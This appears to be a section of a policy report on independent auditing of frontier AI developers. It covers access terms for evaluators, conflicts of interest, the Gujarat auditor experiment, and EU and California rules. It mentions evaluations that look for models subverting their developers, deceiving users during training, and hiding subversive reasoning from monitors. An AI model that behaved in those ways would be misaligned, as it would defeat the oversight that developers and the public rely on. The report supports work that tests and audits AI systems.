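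Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would have produced much the same report about a more dangerous model, the report should do little to change a reader's mind.

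Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would probably have judged it too favourably. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions. In response to Anthropic's comments, Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved some of their methodology without changing any of their conclusions.

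Giving an evaluator more access does not always give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details might help rival developers move faster.

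That is a legitimate concern, but an outsider cannot judge whether each redaction served it. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

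Redactions can be lighter. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

METR has remained willing to disagree with Anthropic when given access. In May, after a review that drew on some non-public material, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

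### Four outside teams at OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Embedded assessors work inside a developer's premises or systems under agreed terms. The terms differ from team to team:

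| Team | What it will examine | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert their developers, whether they try to in tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months, with selected checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that its tests and monitors may have missed | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
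| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and has a preliminary agreement to also test OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some of them.

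Transluce, a non-profit research lab, comes closest to auditing whether the list of tests is complete, because it will examine what OpenAI's evaluations cover as well as how good they are. The transcripts may help it find gaps. For example, if models sometimes deceive users during training in a way that no evaluation measures, Transluce could recommend a new test. But OpenAI selects the evaluations that Transluce sees, and they cover only alignment, so tests of misuse, such as help with weapons, are left out. Six weeks is also a short time for this work, though OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

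Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. If OpenAI declined to show three of ten evaluations Transluce asked for, for example, readers would know to discount a favourable verdict.

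Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. If OpenAI's evaluations missed a serious fault that appeared only in that model, the public would not learn of it from Transluce. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

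Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversive reasoning. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that somebody dropped a test, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

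The right to describe the limits of the work improves on some earlier agreements. In contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025, the company's confidential information included the terms of the agreement, the tester's work product and the outputs of unreleased models. A tester under such a contract might be unable to tell readers that its access was too limited to support a conclusion.

### Whether this is the access OpenAI promised

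Critics say the assessors' access is not enough. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that the access was very narrow and that only two of the teams seemed free to talk to employees. She pointed out that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the teams can read Slack, where staff discuss their work.

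These restrictions would make it harder to find missing tests. Staff discussion of a decision to skip a test might appear only in Slack, and an employee worried about that decision might not want OpenAI to know about the conversation.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking key safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and can use a formal process to obtain statements about what they learn informally. According to the announcement, assessors may also receive source code and technical documents when an assessment needs them. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

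Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilot and considers the partners credible. He concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment, but hopes it will lead to something stronger.

The pilot falls short of the wording of the promise, but it could still produce useful evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the announcement, warned that such work might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. The four questions in Apollo's pilot follow that design. For example, a single well-documented counterexample could seriously undermine the claim that reasoning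 behind subversion would be detectable.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of a report from one of these teams need to know how much it depends on trusting the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. The paper has more than 40 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could expect work from such audits.

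At AAL-1, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. In January 2026 this was the best anyone in AI was doing, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. In the invented campaign, an auditor at this level could report that the log the developer supplied contained 114 of the 120 planned tests.

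AAL-2 requires the auditor to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the company as well as in one system. The hypothetical auditor might compare the log with server records, interview staff and ask who approved the missing tests. If everything matched, the auditor could say that several sources supported the developer's account. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. The OpenAI pilot provides some of the evidence AAL-2 requires, but each team sees only a selected part of the company's work.

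At the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take progressively less on trust and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they could rule out deception serious enough to affect their conclusions, such as a hidden second set of tests with worse results. Neither level is feasible yet. Auditors can catch some deception now, but no current audit can assure the public that a determined developer has hidden nothing important.

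Under the proposal, each audit result would also list the assumptions it depends on and would expire when one of them stopped being true. An audit of the invented campaign might expire as soon as the developer patched the model or connected it to a new tool. Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of only confirming the developer's, so they could check what the tests covered as well as whether they were run.

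### Following a finding to its fix

The last record to inspect tracks each finding from the tester's report to the developer's response. It should identify who judged the finding's severity, what changed, which version included the change and who retested it. Inspectors can use this record to spot findings that the developer accepted and then forgot, but not findings that a manager persuaded a tester not to file.

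The 2025 methodology review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models produced part of such a record. OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations, so readers can judge those reasons. But the record covers recommendations about how to run an experiment. OpenAI also compiled it, so readers have to trust that it is complete.

Records of this kind seem to be uncommon. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public responses to outside findings. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that governments, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They kept the 211 findings that reported a problem with an identifiable model or developer and might count as a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the team's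 preset criteria for significant risk.

For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the team found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a particular measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the outside finding.

The rule makes the coding easier to check, but it means that the 86% is not the share of problems that companies ignored. Suppose a developer receives 20 serious findings, fixes 12, announces eight of the fixes, and credits the outside evaluator for three. Under this rule, 17 of the 20 findings, or 85%, would lack a response, although the developer left only eight unfixed. Companies may have good reasons for silence, such as not wanting to tell attackers how a safeguard works or having found the problem themselves before the outsider did.

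The sample contains only findings that evaluators published, and contracts may keep others confidential. The true response rate is higher than the public record suggests if companies mostly fix confidential findings before release, and lower if they mostly ignore them. The Belfer Center team limits its conclusion to the public evidence, which gives little sign that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

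Government responses were somewhat easier to trace. The team found that governments had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in policy, but only one case involved binding action.

A documented response does not prove that the fix works. After the AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI announced that it had changed them, but the institute could not properly test the final version. The team found more formal arrangements for responding to problems, verifying repairs and following up in fields such as food, drugs, transport and finance. An AI developer could adopt a simple version by publishing one line for each serious outside finding, saying whether it accepted the finding, which version contains the fix, and whether the person who found the problem has retested it.

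## Whether a firm the developer hires can judge it independently

An evaluator with good access to a developer's records may still be reluctant to report what it finds. The developer usually chooses the evaluator, which probably wants to be chosen again. This can make published findings too favourable even if nobody lies.

### How a developer can influence its evaluator

The developer first decides whether to use outside testers. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies in 2025, OpenAI named several organisations that had tested o3 before its release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, planned to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to name them. xAI had not commissioned any outside pre-release tests of its model.

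A developer can also choose an evaluator that is unlikely to find much. Suppose five honest evaluators would catch an unsafe model 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time, and would never fail an acceptable one (all invented figures). A reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is unsafe. If the evaluator was picked at random, a clean result should lower that chance to 33%. If the developer picked the weakest evaluator, a clean result should lower it only to 47%, though the two reports could be equally truthful and look exactly alike.

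The developer usually sets the scope of the testing too. An evaluator hired to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks can do that job well without learning that the model flatters its users. In OpenAI's embedded pilot, METR sets its own priorities, but only within a training run that OpenAI selected.

Paying the assessor gives the developer further influence. Many assessors are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that this makes them vulnerable to becoming financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. An assessor may rely on regular contracts from one company, hold shares in it or receive bonuses linked to the company's financial performance. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on the findings removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results. But an assessor that earns most of its income from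 one client still has an incentive to please that client so that its contract is renewed.

The developer may then review the report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators could publish freely about their tests of a released model, but needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from before the release. OpenAI showed evaluators its summaries of their work in advance but made the final decision about what went into its system cards, so an evaluator could object to a misleading summary but not require a change.

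Finally, the developer may hire the evaluator's staff or buy the whole firm. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four organisations in its embedded pilot, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Even if nobody at the developer mentions a job or a buyout, the evaluator's staff can hope for one.

### When Gujarat's factories stopped choosing their auditors

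The strongest experimental evidence on such incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories and changed the audit rules for them.

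In the reformed group, factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so factories could not use pay to influence the reports. An independent team also returned to a random sample of sites to repeat the auditors' measurements ("back-checks"). In the second year, auditors earned more for more accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

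Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation in the measurements. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the central payment or the back-checks. Back-checks might deter false reports even if they cover only a small share of readings, because inspectors will probably repeat at least one of the false readings if an auditor submits many.

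### What carries over to AI

A back-check in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure emissions from the same chimney. Emissions change from day to day, but they are a physical quantity that can be compared with a legal limit. No instrument accurately measures how dangerous a language model is. If one evaluator finds no way past a model's safeguards and another finds one a week later, the first may have been biased, unskilled or unlucky.

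Some of an evaluator's work can be checked against the truth. An auditor can rerun a sample of tests to see whether the reported scores are right. A central body could also plant faults in some of the models it gives evaluators, without saying which, and pay more to evaluators who find the faults without reporting faults in harmless ones. This would come closest to Gujarat's bonus for accuracy, although planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

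These checks mostly measure whether evaluators carried out their tests honestly and competently, and do little to reveal a missing test.

Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, so a factory could not avoid a strict auditor by refusing to be audited, whereas AI developers can often decline an evaluator. Many firms could measure chimney emissions, but few organisations can judge whether a model's training encourages it to deceive people. A lottery that included every evaluator might assign that job to one with the wrong expertise, such as biology.

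The likely bias is also subtler, because an evaluator can please a developer without inventing results. It can choose a less demanding test, accept a narrow scope or describe a worrying result as inconclusive, and a back-check would find nothing false in the report. The experiment gives good reason to expect that who chooses and pays an AI evaluator affects its findings, but not that the effect will be as large as in Gujarat.

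### The evaluators' own rules

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations founded and chaired by Transluce, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to adopt it.

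AEF-1 requires that the developer not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. One checklist item is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

In September 2026, after several frontier companies had called for embedding outside evaluators, the Forum published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it at first, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

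- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. Frontier companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or offer any reward that depends on their findings.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Companies may request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
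- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such a conclusion.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's senior staff who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with employees.

The letter is not binding, and Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed it in a personal capacity. Eight weeks later Transluce announced its pilot with OpenAI, on terms that do not meet the letter's conditions on access and redactions. Accepting them shows how little bargaining power an evaluator has when the alternative is no access. Transluce may still have been right to accept, since six weeks of limited access can produce useful findings.

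### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's members are too close to the industry for the public to see them as independent. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Such a person would probably have less trust in an oil-spill inspector whose money came from a charity funded by oil investors.

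Some of these connections are public because the evaluators disclose them. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that donations from OpenAI employees made up 6% of its 2025 revenue, and donations from Anthropic employees another 32%. Transluce received nothing directly from the companies, and it refuses funding that would give a funder editorial control. But the donors' wealth may depend on the companies' success, and Transluce would lose more than a third of its income without their donations. An evaluator with many donors from Anthropic might be too gentle with Anthropic or too harsh on OpenAI.

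People involved in the Forum replied to the article by directing Bak-Coleman to the AEF-1 standard. In a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the standard leaves serious gaps.

The employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. It misses those who recently left, recently finished consulting work or have a job offer. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives the example of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, during which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. The checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organizations. METR disclosed the talks itself, in a source Bak-Coleman links to, but answering the checklist's question did not require it to.

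AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Two American heart associations go further than disclosure. They let experts with ties to a competing drug maker discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

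To illustrate the remaining gaps, Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator who co-founded an AI company with his sister and gave her his shares when he left. Their father's charity funds his new evaluation organisation, and their father has considered investing in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there. He also fears that a critical report would end his access. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

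AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers most of this story, but it depends on evaluators recognising their own conflicts, which is why journals ask specific questions. The Forum could fix much of the problem by adding questions about the past four years, job offers, close relatives and donors' investments. The open letter already goes further than AEF-1 on competitors, because it says that no frontier company should own or govern an evaluator.

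Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charities and that former employees have sold their shares. Such steps would reduce the conflicts of interest, but Bak-Coleman's argument is about the structure of the field and whether the public can trust it, not anyone's motives.

### Why refusing payment is not enough

METR does not take payment for evaluations, so it has no fee to lose if it displeases a developer, but it can still lose access to the developer's models. As *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts it, METR has dealt with its dependence on funding, but anyone who tests models before release does so "at the pleasure of the companies". Only the developer can provide an unreleased model, and few companies build frontier models. An evaluator that works with four of them and loses one has lost a quarter of its subject matter, even if it is well funded.

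Access also brings benefits that do not appear in any accounts, such as helping an evaluator attract staff, donations and attention from governments. Free computing credits are worth money too, even though the evaluator can use them only for its research.

METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reports and continued to receive access, so criticism does not always end a relationship. But readers cannot see which sentences an evaluator softened to keep its access, or how many evaluators were never given access because a developer expected them to be difficult. The best evidence that access does not depend on favourable findings would be a developer's written commitment, made before the evaluator starts work, to give it access for future rounds of testing.

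An evaluator that refuses fees also needs donations. In January 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders announced, without naming recipients, that they would give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimated at up to $37.8 billion. If even a small part of that money went to AI safety organisations, the founders would be funding many of Anthropic's potential evaluators.

A developer that hosts the tests can also watch the evaluator work. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy from developers as much as developers need it from them. A developer that can read every prompt an evaluator sends could train its next model to do well on them, which would make the evaluator's second round of tests less informative than the first. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it could avoid keeping evaluators'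 data if they asked, but that this was not always technically possible for new models.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees, who know where the records are and which tests were dropped. In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

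Korbak said that OpenAI explained the dismissal only verbally, citing "the way I communicated with METR". Korbak replied publicly, "Talking to METR was my job."

OpenAI told Wang it had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on earlier news reports, she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

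Balesni had been working across companies to keep AI systems monitorable. In a joint letter, the three said that Balesni had kept managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They denied leaking information about OpenAI's newest model to the press, and feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or narrowing outside auditors' access.

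OpenAI gave a different account of all three dismissals. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. An internal memo praised the researchers' contributions to safety and denied any retaliation. OpenAI did not say publicly what information they had mishandled or which policies they had broken.

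Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the published statements. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share something the rules forbid. The rules may also have been unclear, since the researchers' letter describes policies on the incident as "being developed in real time". OpenAI included METR in its embedded pilot the following month, so the researchers' worst fear about METR did not come true.

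Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make evaluations worse. An employee who does not know what got a colleague fired may tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing rules on what staff may tell evaluators and by letting someone outside the management chain hear appeals.

### Why developers limit access and publication

Developers have good reasons for some of their restrictions. Each additional person with deep access to an unreleased model might leak it or have their laptop stolen. A detailed report of a successful attack can help others repeat it. Rivals would like to know how a developer trains its models, and customers may not want strangers reading their conversations. The Forum's open letter accepts all of these as grounds for withholding information.

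OpenAI set out its own approach in September 2026 in a document by its assurance lead, Lama Ahmad. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the document's four areas for assessment and seven principles. Assessors would examine OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the stated conditions, and whether training rewards deception. They would also attack the safeguards with "grey box" access, meaning they would know part of how the system works.

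Ahmad wants assessors to challenge OpenAI's assumptions and identify risks it may have missed. They could then question what the tests cover as well as how they are run, which a contractor with a fixed list of prompts can't easily do. But the document also reflects OpenAI's priorities, and an assessor might think something outside the four areas matters more.

Under the same principles, developers would get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and could request redactions. A delay is normal in computer security, because announcing an unrepaired flaw makes it easier to exploit. Without an end date, though, a developer could postpone an embarrassing report for as long as it says a repair is under way. The same reasoning favours the letter's limits on redactions. A developer will find it harder to use security as an excuse if it must give a specific reason for a redaction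 and accept a date when it ends.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Influence it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A central body assigns evaluators | Choosing a lenient firm, and rewarding it with more work | Control of access and, possibly, of scope |
| Accreditation | Hiring an unqualified or closely tied firm | Competition for clients among accredited firms |
| Cooling-off periods | Hopes of a job with the developer | Hopes of a job after the period ends |
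| Several evaluators on one question | Pressure on any one of them to soften its report | Biases and blind spots they share |
| Government testers | Dependence on the developer's money | Dependence on access, if testing is voluntary |

Having a central body assign auditors is closest to the Gujarat reforms. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits neutrally. They prefer private auditors under federal oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence of federal agencies.

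This would prevent a developer from choosing the weakest of the five evaluators in the invented example. But the fee scheme is voluntary, whereas Gujarat's factories had to be audited. The developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join, unless customers or insurers insist on it. The clearinghouse would also need to match evaluators to the work, perhaps by holding a separate lottery among those qualified for each subject.

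Accreditation depends on defining independence in a way that an official can check. The European Commission's AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Its page *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office discussed the system with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. They were generally positive but raised concerns, and the AI Office says its views may change. A score would be more informative than a simple pass, because an evaluator may be financially independent but have staff who recently left the developer.

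Cooling-off periods would stop evaluators from moving straight to a company they have just judged. OpenAI included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in the protocols for its embedded pilot. Longer periods offer more protection but make recruitment harder. People may hesitate to join a firm that tests all the leading developers if they must then wait two years before working for any of them. Some of the best evaluators also learned their skills at those developers, so a ban on hiring recent employees would reduce bias but also exclude people with useful knowledge.

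Giving the same question to more than one evaluator addresses several kinds of influence. If a lottery assigned two of the five invented evaluators to test the same model separately, and their searches were independent, there would be a 23% chance that both would miss an unsafe model. Two clean results would then lower the reader's estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 19%, compared with 33% after one. An evaluator also has more reason to report a problem if another might reveal it. The benefit shrinks if the two share donors, training and methods. In its September document, OpenAI expects assessors to take different parts of a safety case according to their expertise, which widens coverage but leaves no second assessor on the same part who could contradict the first.

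In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht proposes separating testing from politics more clearly. Evaluation firms that also campaign for AI rules are easy to accuse of promoting demand for their own services. Leicht wants these firms to become more like ordinary businesses, with less of a mission, and wants governments and civil society groups, not developers, to hire and direct them. But a firm with no mission might care even more about pleasing whoever pays it, so the plan depends on enough clients wanting strict tests.

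Government testers do not need a developer's fees or donations, although they can face political pressure to support a national industry. The UK's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, but it could not properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards. It needed the right version of the model and enough time to attack it, which only OpenAI could provide.

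## What laws and standards say about how much testing is enough

None of the main laws and technical guides in force in December 2026 sets a point at which a developer may stop testing an AI model, such as after a certain number of attempts by testers of a certain skill. They mostly govern the steps a developer takes, what it discloses and how evaluators conduct themselves. Most leave the developer to decide how much testing is enough.

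### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The article does not specify the protocols. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that most of these providers have signed, fills in some of the detail. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a provider has complied with the Act.

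The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, starting from a broad list that includes major accidents and harm to public mental health. A provider following this process might have added sycophancy, the fault OpenAI missed in GPT-4o, but the process does not guarantee it. For each risk, signatories write scenarios and run evaluations, including open-ended testing meant to reveal unexpected behaviour.

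The chapter is more specific about test conditions. Elicitation must at least match what the attackers in the scenario could manage. Evaluation teams must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is the closest it comes to a numerical standard, but it measures time rather than what the testers achieved. The invented 15-day campaign would fall short. So would Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra, although a developer could reply that its own staff or other evaluators had longer.

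Signatories must also use qualified outside evaluators unless they searched early and found nobody suitable, or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with regard to a given risk. Signatories that found nobody suitable must allow for the extra uncertainty. A model counts as similarly safe or safer only if the signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur, the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from minor increases that do not matter to the risk), and no other known difference is likely to raise the risk.

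This second exception lets a provider test less, which saves repeated work on minor variants of a model but can also leave gaps in the earlier model's testing unfilled. The earlier model must either have gone through the chapter's full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. A model that qualifies by date may never have been tested to the chapter's standard, although the provider must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

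The provider also largely sets its own pass mark. It defines levels of risk, chooses a safety margin and justifies both to the EU's AI Office. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice.

The AI Office receives a report with all the relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and it can ask for more. Five samples can show an official what a test was like, but they are a weak check on its results. If a tenth of the answers were harmful, five random samples would include a harmful one only 41% of the time.

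Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand information, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, describes technical discussions with providers as the first choice, with formal powers in reserve.

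The Commission can also test a model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand at least the access the provider's employees have, and make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission is testing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These terms are much stronger than those of OpenAI's embedded pilot. If the Commission suspected that a test was missing, it could run the test without the developer's consent, but the regulation also doesn't specify how much testing the Commission should do.

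### California, New York and the federal government

The law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) summarises four main duties under California's SB 53. Developers covered by the law must publish a framework for managing severe risks, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and describe any third-party evaluations, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. A large developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

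Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so the promises in that framework are legally enforceable. A developer that promised to have two outside teams test every model for a month could be fined for stopping after a week. One that promised only "appropriate" testing would be much harder to penalise, so the law may encourage developers to make vague promises.

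New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. That autumn, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state laws, had described the bill as similar to SB 53 and expected that amendments might bring the two closer. Like SB 53, the Act relies on published frameworks and incident reports and does not require a set amount of testing.

In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors. SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show their expertise and independence, and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. They may accept payment from the companies they assess if the payment does not depend on the result. No company has to hire one. If someone later sues over harm caused by a model, an audit under the law's standards will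 count as relevant evidence but will not decide the case.

The other law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors who offer certain audits to register with the state from January 2029. It forbids them to seek a job with a company while auditing it. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an early version would have extended the ban to 12 months after the audit, but the final version does not mention that period. Both laws govern who may audit and on what terms, as AEF-1 does for its members, but neither specifies how much auditors must examine.

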